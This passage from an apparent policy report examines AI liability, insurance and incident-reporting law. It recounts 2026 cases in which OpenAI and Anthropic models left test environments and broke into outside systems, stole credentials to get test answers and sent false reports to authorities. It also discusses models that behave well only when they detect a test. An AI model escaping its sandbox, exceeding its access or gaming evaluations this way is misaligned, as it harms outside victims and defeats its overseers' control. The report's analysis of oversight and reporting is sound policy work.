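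Both companies changed their products over this period, and the dates help to show which changes a particular lawsuit could have caused.

| Date | Change | Timing and other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users | Four months before the Raine suit, and within days of users' complaints |
| August 2025 | ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions | About three weeks before the Raine suit |
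| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls | A month after the Raine suit, during wide press coverage and a federal inquiry into chatbots |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updated ChatGPT to respond better to signs of psychosis and self-harm | After the Raine suit but before the seven November suits |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats | A year after the first suit against it, and weeks after California passed a law on companion chatbots |

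OpenAI's parental controls are the most plausible example of a lawsuit changing a product. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it would soon introduce the controls and admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, though it may already have been working on both. Character.AI's ban is harder to attribute to lawsuits, because the company's announcement mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, and two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before.

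The withdrawn update is the clearest case of a change caused by something other than liability. Users found the flattery ridiculous and posted examples online, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. Liability could still have contributed to a change made before the Raine suit, because OpenAI's lawyers would have known about the Character.AI case. The states' 2026 suits can't have caused any of the changes in the table unless OpenAI anticipated the suits.

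This record is consistent with companies acting quickly on visible, shocking harms when courts, the press, legislators and customers pressure them at the same time. It doesn't show how much liability would achieve by itself.

These harms were also unusually easy to trace. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, so they had a written record of what the chatbot had said, and they knew whom to sue. Trout thinks users can judge everyday AI products fairly well, but he mentions chatbots that slowly reinforce delusions as an exception. Even so, a delusional user often has relatives who notice, while a company whose AI agent skipped half of a market analysis may keep the full record and never have a reason to read it.

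Galasso and Luo's work on medical devices suggests that this difference matters. For two decades, the US Food and Drug Administration collected reports of injuries and malfunctions for about 100 categories of device in a database closed to the public. Galasso and Luo found that whether such reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of a lawsuit. A manufacturer is less likely to be sued over a fault if potential plaintiffs cannot see that others have reported it.

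There is no comparable evidence on how AI developers treat faults that nobody outside the company has noticed. The studies of drillers, doctors and device makers measured recorded violations, treatments and injuries, so they cannot show whether the threat of paying would make a company look for a fault that has not yet hurt anyone, or repair one that only its own engineers know about.

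## Can insurers price a fault they cannot see?

An insurer can give a developer a reason to look for hidden faults and repair them, but only if it charges less for a repaired model. In the worked example, with strict liability and $10 billion of compulsory cover, the $40 million fix cut a fair premium from $100 million to $20 million and prevented $4 million in lost sales.

Now suppose the insurer can't tell whether a developer has made the fix, so it has to charge the same either way. If it guesses that half its customers have made the fix, it charges each $60 million. The fix then saves a developer only the $4 million in lost sales, so no developer buys it. Once the insurer realises this, it raises everyone's premium to $100 million.

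An imperfect inspection can restore the developer's incentive to fix the fault. Suppose the insurer charges $100 million if a model fails an inspection and $20 million if it passes. If unrepaired models fail 60% of the time and repaired ones 10%, the developer expects to pay $68 million without the fix and $28 million with it. The fix also avoids $4 million in lost sales, so it saves $44 million in total, slightly more than its $40 million cost. It stops being worthwhile if the gap between the two failure rates falls below 45 percentage points.

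### When insurance has made people safer

Car insurance shows that drivers' behavior depends on what the insurer can see. Trout cites a study of traffic deaths that found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers bought insurance. But in another study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer.

According to his 2025 paper, insurance reduces harm overall, despite moral hazard, only when people are already taking too little care and the insurer has the means and the motive to make them take more. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) uses fire insurance as an example. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gains nothing from their safety. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does gain, because it would have to pay for every house a fire reached.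 Similarly, an insurer that covered all the frontier developers would gain from safety research that each of them would rather leave to the others.

Whether insurers do this work depends on several conditions, and frontier AI meets only some of them.

Insurers can improve most on existing incentives when accidents are rare, large and harmful to outsiders, because companies already learn quickly from frequent accidents and customers already punish faults that hurt them. In the pollution studies that Trout reviews, insurance against frequent small releases sometimes made matters worse, while insurance against rare, serious ones, such as leaks from underground tanks, reduced harm. An AI failure that damages strangers' computers is much more like the rare, serious releases.

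People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million, since inspecting one big customer is cheaper than inspecting thousands of small ones. When insurers enter a new market with small policies, they often do little analysis and learn the risk from claims as they come in. This may work for chatbot errors, but not for a disaster that has never happened, because there are no past claims to learn from.

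Trout therefore wants a narrow requirement, under which a few frontier developers would each buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. He would not let them use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. But from his conversations with insurers, he expects the market to fail to supply much more than $500 million of cover per developer, so he favours a mutual insurer.

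Clear liability matters because an insurer can cut its losses by helping customers avoid blame instead of accidents. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have concentrated on teaching them to avoid lawsuits. Workers' compensation worked much better. In the 1910s American states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, although technology also improved. Liability for frontier AI would be clear under the ARCH Act but isn't under current law. Geistfeld objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that the usual case for strict liability overlooks how wider liability would affect insurance.

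Insurers struggle when harm appears long after they set the premium. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, too late for premiums to change anyone's behaviour. With latent misalignment, a delay of only a few years could cause the same problem, because developers replace their models so often.

Finally, competition can discourage insurers from working to prevent losses. An insurer that pays to make its customers safer also makes them more attractive to rivals, who can offer them a lower premium. American Nuclear Insurers employs its own nuclear engineers, but it has no competitors for some of the cover it sells. AI insurers are mostly small companies competing for new business, so they are poorly placed to do this preventive work, however much frontier AI needs it. Trout doesn't expect insurers to do it unless governments step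 in.

### What cyber insurers were supposed to do

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) base their pessimism in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* on insurance against hacking. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand that market. Officials and companies hoped it would improve security, as fire insurance encourages people to install smoke detectors. Insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts to customers who used them. Insurers could also update their requirements every year, while a government might take many years to pass one rule.

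The market did grow, but most insurers came to set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security had little reason to expect a discount. Schwarcz, a law professor, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, give several explanations for this.

Insurers had poor data on cyberattacks. From 2002, state laws made companies report thefts of personal information, but companies could usually keep quiet about ransomware or espionage, and most did. The threats also changed as attackers adapted to new defences. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

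Checking a customer's security was difficult too. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it required a second proof of identity at login even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that many insurers avoided more accurate checks for fear of losing customers.

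The worked example shows how competition could do the same to AI insurance. Suppose a rival insurer drops the inspection and charges every developer $25 million. Developers that had made the fix were paying $28 million on average, so they switch, and then have no reason to fix their next model. The rival should now be charging $100 million. But each disaster has only a 1% chance, so the rival could collect premiums for years before discovering its mistake.

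Even an insurer's claims files may not show which defences work. Insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee breach investigations, and those lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, in case victims use the record in court. Insurers also worried that a single fault in Windows or Amazon's cloud service could hit many customers at once, so they limited how much cover they sold and excluded some catastrophes.

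Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of this to happen again with AI. In some ways the data will be worse, since the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model. They make an exception for frequent, easily seen accidents, such as self-driving car crashes. For the rest, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests now. Congress didn't pass a general reporting law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting.

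### Trout's answer

Trout agrees that insurers could fail in this way, but he thinks they can learn from cyber insurance. Testers can attack a live AI system quite cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Cyber insurers have also begun to scan customers' systems continuously and now agree on some safeguards that every customer must have. An insurer that can't work out what a safeguard is worth can still refuse to cover a developer that lacks it.

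This is a good answer for safeguards an outsider can check, such as whether a test environment is connected to the internet. It helps less with a fault in the model itself, because a scan wouldn't show the fault.

Trout also argues that even crude premiums do some good. Cyber insurers may not know which customers are careful, but the industry has charged enough to make money. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks hit companies around the world, claims came to only about 32% of premiums. Trout blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, but the pandemic can't explain a surge in ransomware claims that began in 2019.

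A premium that rises with a developer's sales or deployment can still discourage the developer from taking on too much risk. In the earlier example, if entering the second market raised the premium by the $40 million of expected harm, the developer would stay out, even if the insurer knew nothing about its safety work. But the premium would be the same whether or not the developer fixed the fault, so it would give the developer no reason to fix it.

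### Exclusions, silent cover and specialist policies

By late 2026, many large insurers had sought permission to stop covering AI under ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has published three exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest removes coverage for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation from general liability policies. Another removes coverage only for harms such as defamation, and the third applies to injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

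Allen's September 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest account of insurers' retreat from covering AI. He reports that more than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, and that regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. Some insurers may never use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover for a claim that wrongly accuses it of using AI. The Insurance Services Office is now drafting exclusions for AI agents.

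Most existing policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. Allen cites an industry report estimating that such policies hold more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Since the insurer hasn't charged anything for the AI risk, it can't reward a customer for reducing it. The customer also can't be sure the insurer will pay a claim. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers didn't have to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

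A small specialist market covers AI explicitly. Allen describes these policies, among others:

| Seller | What the policy covers | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations | $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | AI agents that meet its AIUC-1 standard | $50 million per customer |
| Munich Re | Performance below an agreed level | Pays only on an agreed measure, such as an error rate |
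| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Only claims made while the policy is in force |

Frontier developers need far more than this. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is 1.5% of the cost of the $20 billion disaster in the worked example.

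Allen fears that businesses will stop adopting AI if they can't insure it. He wants governments to license independent verification organisations so that insurers can see how customers use AI. Fathom, which promotes such organisations, sponsored his paper, though the paper's figures on exclusions come from other sources.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such worries are exaggerated. They expect specialist AI cover to grow like cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. The head of Chubb similarly thinks insurers can handle AI as they have handled earlier emerging risks (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*), though Chubb is among the companies that have filed for exclusions. The market may well grow as they expect, but cyber insurance grew large without rewarding good security, so a large AI insurance market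 wouldn't necessarily make models safer.

Falling prices in the cyber market also make it hard for insurers to be strict. Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) reports that global rates fell in the third quarter of 2026 for the thirteenth quarter in a row. But one insurance executive said many insurers had "tapped their brakes" since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

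### Is an exclusion a warning?

An exclusion may be a price signal, meaning that insurers have studied the risk and found it too high. Some evidence supports this reading. The number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, which sells insurance against them. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas cites a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI.

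Alternatively, insurers may exclude AI because nobody knows what to charge. The known losses range from about 800 Canadian dollars, which an airline paid over its chatbot's bad advice, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In a 2025 market survey by the association for Lloyd's of London insurers, most answers rested on opinion instead of data. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk". In October, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*), though brokers have an interest in keeping cover on sale.

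The wording of the exclusions mostly supports this second explanation. Insurers that had measured the risk would probably exclude the most dangerous uses and charge more for the rest. W.R. Berkley's wording would treat a company that uses AI to draft emails the same as one that lets an agent move money. Insurers may also be adding some exclusions so they can sell AI cover separately, as they did with cyber risk. Even if insurers knew the odds exactly, they would have reason to avoid the largest losses, because they could be unable to pay thousands of claims at once.

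A blanket exclusion doesn't reward anyone for choosing a safer model. The business that used the AI bears the loss, and might then demand better safety from the developer. But OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. A customer that pays OpenAI $2 million a year and loses $50 million through a fault in the model could usually recover no more than $2 million.

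### What an underwriter would need to see

A fault the developer already knows about, as in the worked example, is the easiest to price. The developer could give the insurer its list of known faults and a way to reproduce each one, and the insurer could check whether each repair worked. To discourage omissions, the policy could let the insurer pay the victims and then reclaim the money from a developer that had hidden a fault, though this wouldn't deter a developer with almost no assets.

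An insurer could look for undiscovered faults by putting every model through the same tests and comparing how often each one misbehaves. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, or about 8%. That is frequent enough to measure, but telling a model with an 8% rate from one with a 4% rate would take roughly 550 runs of each by the usual statistical standards. Rare faults are much harder to find. An insurer would need to see about 30 million tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in ten million.

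The insurer would also have to choose the tests itself and keep them secret, because a developer whose premium depended on a score would train its models to improve that score. The insurer would need access to the models, too. Gallagher Re found that insurers can't evaluate frontier models that developers release only to selected users, and public benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models.

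Records of claims and near misses would be most useful if each gave the model's version, how much people had used it, what it had access to and which safeguards were on. An insurer could then compare losses with and without a safeguard, which cyber insurers often couldn't do. Allen proposes a national database of AI incidents, partly modelled on the confidential system through which American pilots report near misses. If the database left out companies' names to encourage reporting, it would have the same weakness for pricing as the states' anonymous summaries.

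Even good records and tests may not reveal the fault in a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. An insurer that couldn't rule this out would have to charge careful and careless developers for much the same hidden risk.

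## Do reporting duties bring hidden failures to light, and does liability discourage it?

Courts, insurers and regulators can respond to a hidden failure only after somebody finds it and tells them. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during safety tests. How those break-ins became public is the best evidence so far of how much reporting laws contribute to disclosure.

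### How the break-ins became public

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and stopped the attack itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had also reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it didn't know which model was behind them.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards turned off. The models had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

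According to OpenAI's later technical report, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI started an investigation. The next day, OpenAI staff found that the agents held the same stolen credentials that Hugging Face had been investigating.

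OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. It took the system offline, added restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

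OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the search began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In the most serious, a model took login details from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model put harmful software online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

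On 9 September Anthropic announced a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff had found the records in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

More incidents emerged in October. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the State Department about 20 visa applications that a model had submitted during testing. The model had submitted 19 of them in August, the month after Anthropic announced its first three incidents. Philadelphia police had also received a made-up tip about an unsolved murder from another test.

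| Incident | Who found it | Time until the public knew | What prompted disclosure | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days for the attack, 10 for who was responsible | Hugging Face's own announcement and an alert at OpenAI | Hugging Face, and to a lesser extent users of other services |
| Anthropic's first three, the earliest in April | Anthropic | At least three months for the earliest | OpenAI's announcement | Three outside organisations |
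| Anthropic's fourth, January | Anthropic | More than seven months | Preparing records for METR | Outside organisations |
| False murder tip, July | Anthropic | More than two months | Anthropic's report to the authorities | Philadelphia police |
| Visa applications, May and August | Anthropic | More than four months for the first | Anthropic's report to the authorities | State Department, which processed none of them |

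Neither company's July announcement mentions compensation. OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it special access to models for improving its defences. Anthropic said it was working to repair the damage with the organisations it had reached. This help is useful, but a company that chooses what to offer its victims doesn't bear the full cost of the harm.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. But the White House's AI task force said Anthropic had discovered its misuse of government systems only in late September. If that misuse includes the tip, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference. A duty to monitor the tests might have helped more.

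No reporting law appears to have prompted any of the July or September announcements. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify its models' victim, OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search, and preparations for an outside review exposed what that search had missed. Voluntary disclosure thus helped uncover further failures, but it began with a victim that was able to detect the attack and willing to publish it. At least two of Anthropic's victims had not detected the attacks on them.

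Outside testers can also reveal failures, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access in the tests where the model misbehaved.

The public cases may be a small part of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, far more than the companies had disclosed. Many may be trivial, but outsiders can't check how the companies separate trivial incidents from serious ones.

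### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software around a model that lets it act. The instructions had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access anyway. Anthropic thought the models had therefore mistaken real companies for part of the exercise.

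By September, Anthropic blamed the models' behaviour too. It described two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real, and recklessness in pursuing its task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

Experiments had changed the company's view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5, the model that had put harmful software online, from various points in the record and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise a real system. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

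In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When researchers reran that model, it usually continued the attack, so the earlier stop may have been luck.

An insurer relying on the July account would have looked mainly at the test set-up, which an inspector can check, and might have missed a fault in the models themselves. A single report filed quickly can therefore mislead the people who use it. Developers should report promptly, but the law also needs to require them to update the report as they learn more.

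### Applying California's definition to the break-ins

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied its definition of a critical safety incident to the Hugging Face breach in July. Only the clause on deception could have applied, and it has three conditions:

- **The model deceived its developer to get around its controls.** The models bypassed restrictions and tried to complete their developer's test with stolen answers, which might count. But they may simply have used every means they could find, and the public didn't yet know whether they had tried to hide it.
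- **This happened outside a test designed to produce it.** OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company, so the breach arguably meets this condition.
- **It showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to meet. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial harm, so it was a long way from the mass casualties or $1 billion of damage in the law. It did show that the models were good at hacking, but most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do.

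Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law may not have required a report. California took the same view, saying the breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

SB 1047 would have fitted the breach better, because its definition of a safety incident covered critical failures of a developer's controls and models that acted without a user's request, even if no deception was involved. But the incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have argued that SB 1047 didn't apply either.

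SB 53's deception clause is an even poorer fit for Anthropic's first four incidents. Anthropic says its models never tried to conceal evidence of what they had done, so it is hard to argue that they deceived their developer. Yet it considers their behaviour more severe than anything it had previously reported in its models. A law can therefore miss serious misalignment because the model didn't try to hide it.

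Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition is circular. A developer may need a long investigation to learn whether a model deceived it or has become more dangerous, but it may have no duty to report until it knows the answer.

Even a compulsory report would have revealed little, because the state law, SB 53, requires little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had received, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted the developer. OpenAI later answered the last question in its technical report, which described the warnings in May, June and July. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that account, since SB 53 would not have required it.

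### Proposals to widen the duty

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report incidents that are likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks. Such incidents include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological skills, and failures of safety or security. Developers would have to report theft of a model or loss of control even if it did no harm. Regulators could update the list as they learned which incidents mattered.

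A flexible duty like this would probably have covered the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, but companies need to know in advance what to report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this problem to one with the 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

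A broad duty could also produce more reports than officials can handle. To reduce the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most incidents and quick ones for the few that need an urgent response. A company still dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and the details later, which would also have suited Anthropic, whose account changed over time.

A newer proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, even though the sponsors cited the breach when they introduced the bill on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bipartisan House bill requires reports of a short list of events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million of damage and loss of control. But it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The draft was dated 13 July, before the breach became public.

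Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House's new AI framework had a similar gap, with no process for publicly reporting harm that models cause before release. All the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins happened during testing, and developers often test their most capable models with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to set stronger security requirements throughout development.

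The change would help, because a developer can't report an incident it never notices. It could also help OpenAI commercially. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he added that the safeguards might still be necessary. California could limit the harm to competition by applying the new duties only to large developers, as it already does with the most demanding duties in SB 53.

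### Does liability make developers look away?

A wider reporting duty could make developers less willing to investigate failures, as Ramakrishnan fears liability may do. In a negligence case, a developer's own records may be the victims' best evidence.

Suppose the developer in the worked example hasn't discovered the fault but could find it with a cheap search. As before, a $40 million fix would cut expected harm from $200 million to $40 million, and victims have a 10% chance of proving negligence. If the developer finds the fault and doesn't fix it, its records raise that chance to 90%. The table shows the developer's expected cost, including lost sales.

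| Liability rule | Doesn't look | Looks and fixes the fault | Looks and leaves the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $25 million | $41 million | $185 million |
| Strict liability, and victims can always trace the harm | $205 million | $81 million | $205 million |
| Strict liability, and victims can trace one harm in five unless the developer searched | $45 million | $81 million | $205 million |

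Under a negligence rule, the developer does best by not looking for the fault. Courts could change this by treating a failure to look as negligence. If that raised the victims' chance of winning above 18%, the developer would search for the fault and fix it. A legislature could also require certain tests. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do risk assessments badly or not at all if they must report only what an assessment finds and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

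Strict liability removes the problem if victims can always trace the harm. The developer pays whether or not it knew about the fault, so it wants to find the fault before anyone gets hurt. But if the search creates records that help victims identify the developer's model as the cause, the developer again prefers not to know about the fault, even though nobody has to prove that it was careless (last row of the table).

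Strict liability also gives a developer little reason to disclose what it has found. A developer may search thoroughly, fix what it can and still keep quiet about past harm that nobody has traced to it. Its records could expose it to punitive damages if they show it knew about a serious fault and released the model anyway.

The 2026 break-ins show that the threat of lawsuits doesn't always keep companies quiet. OpenAI admitted that its staff had seen no need to stop a test on 27 June, and that it had resumed testing two days after finding agents in control of an internal system. Anthropic wrote that checking the internet connections before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A victim's lawyer could use these statements as evidence of carelessness.

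However, neither company was risking much, because the known losses were tiny compared with what the companies were worth and Hugging Face had already announced its breach. A developer that had done $20 billion of damage would have more reason to keep such details to itself. OpenAI was also careful in its investigation. It says it hired some of its outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers, which can help keep the experts' findings out of court. But it also let METR and Redwood Research publish an independent report on its models' behaviour.

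Anthropic's new explanation could also matter in court. A judge can easily assess whether a company should have checked a network connection. But biased reasoning that the company's tests failed to predict is more like the unpredictable behaviour that Weil thinks negligence law doesn't cover. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't need to know which explanation was right.

Medicine offers some evidence that companies may overestimate the legal cost of disclosing failures. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), Kachalia and colleagues found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling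 elsewhere in Michigan. Patients usually know which hospital treated them, whereas the victim of an AI agent may not know whose model attacked it, so an AI developer that discloses a failure gives potential claimants more new information than a hospital does.

### The White House changes its approach

In October the White House tried to make companies report incidents by threatening them. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the administration's Super Intelligence Force demanded that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. Curi and colleagues report that it called doing so "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

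The task force didn't say what would happen to a company that refused, and Eastland reported at the time that the threatened consequences were "unspecified". Developers that wanted to stay on good terms with the government had a reason to comply, but a developer with a serious secret could not tell whether reporting it would be worse than hiding it.

*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the task force changed its approach on 12 November, urging federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. An official said that the standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing important information.

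The advice concerns what agencies do, so it need not stop a victim from suing and is compatible with Bessent's refusal to shield AI companies from liability. But a developer still has to worry about private lawsuits, which could cost far more than a regulator's fine. A developer that reports in the eleventh month may also fear that an agency will use the report after the limit expires. Agencies could remove that fear by promising permanent protection for anything a company reports in time.

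A general limit on penalties would also help companies that report nothing. It would work better if it applied only to companies that report promptly and fix the problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency has done roughly this for decades. It waives the punitive part of a fine when a company finds, reports and corrects its own violation, but it can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes violations that cause serious actual harm.

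Short and Toffel studied this policy in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) and found that companies were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. This evidence suggests that the task force should have combined the threat it tried in October with the promise it tried in November.

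### What protected reporting did for aviation

Since the 1970s, American aviation has protected people who report safety problems. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while descending towards Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

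The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. It removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

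NASA has received more than two million reports and issued thousands of safety alerts based on them. These figures show that people use the system, but not how many crashes it has prevented. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but over that time regulators also required new warning equipment and aircraft became more reliable. NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

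Denmark provides a clearer test of whether protection makes people report. A 2001 law required air traffic controllers and other aviation workers to report incidents, and protected those who did from punishment. In *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003), Nørbjerg says that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. He worked for the air traffic control service, so he was describing his own employer's success. Because the law also made reporting compulsory, the increase doesn't show what protection would have done alone. Still, a sudden rise in mistakes is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

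In the AI cases, as in the TWA crash, an early warning did not reach others who could have used it. OpenAI saw its agents misbehave in May, and Anthropic's models had already broken into outside systems by April. If OpenAI had shared its warnings with other developers, Anthropic might have searched its records two months sooner.

But the airline and its insurer would usually pay for a crash, not the pilot who files a report, whereas an AI developer that reports a break-in may have to pay for it. Aviation's scheme would therefore be easiest to apply to the developer's employees. An engineer could report a fault to a neutral body, which would check whether other companies had the same problem, and the law would protect the engineer from dismissal. The company would still have a reason to discourage staff from writing things down.

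### Protecting the report but not the harm

A law can protect what a company tells officials without excusing the damage it did. On international flights, for example, airlines must pay up to roughly $200,000 for a passenger's death or injury even if they were not at fault, and any protection for pilots' reports doesn't change that. In the United States, the official investigators' report on the cause of an accident can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but victims can use their own experts and other evidence of what happened.

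The 2022 federal law on cyberattacks takes a similar approach. Plaintiffs can't use a company's report to the government, or drafts it wrote solely for that purpose, as evidence in court, but they can still demand the company's ordinary logs and emails. An AI law could do the same, so that a developer could give officials a frank explanation without making its legal position much worse.

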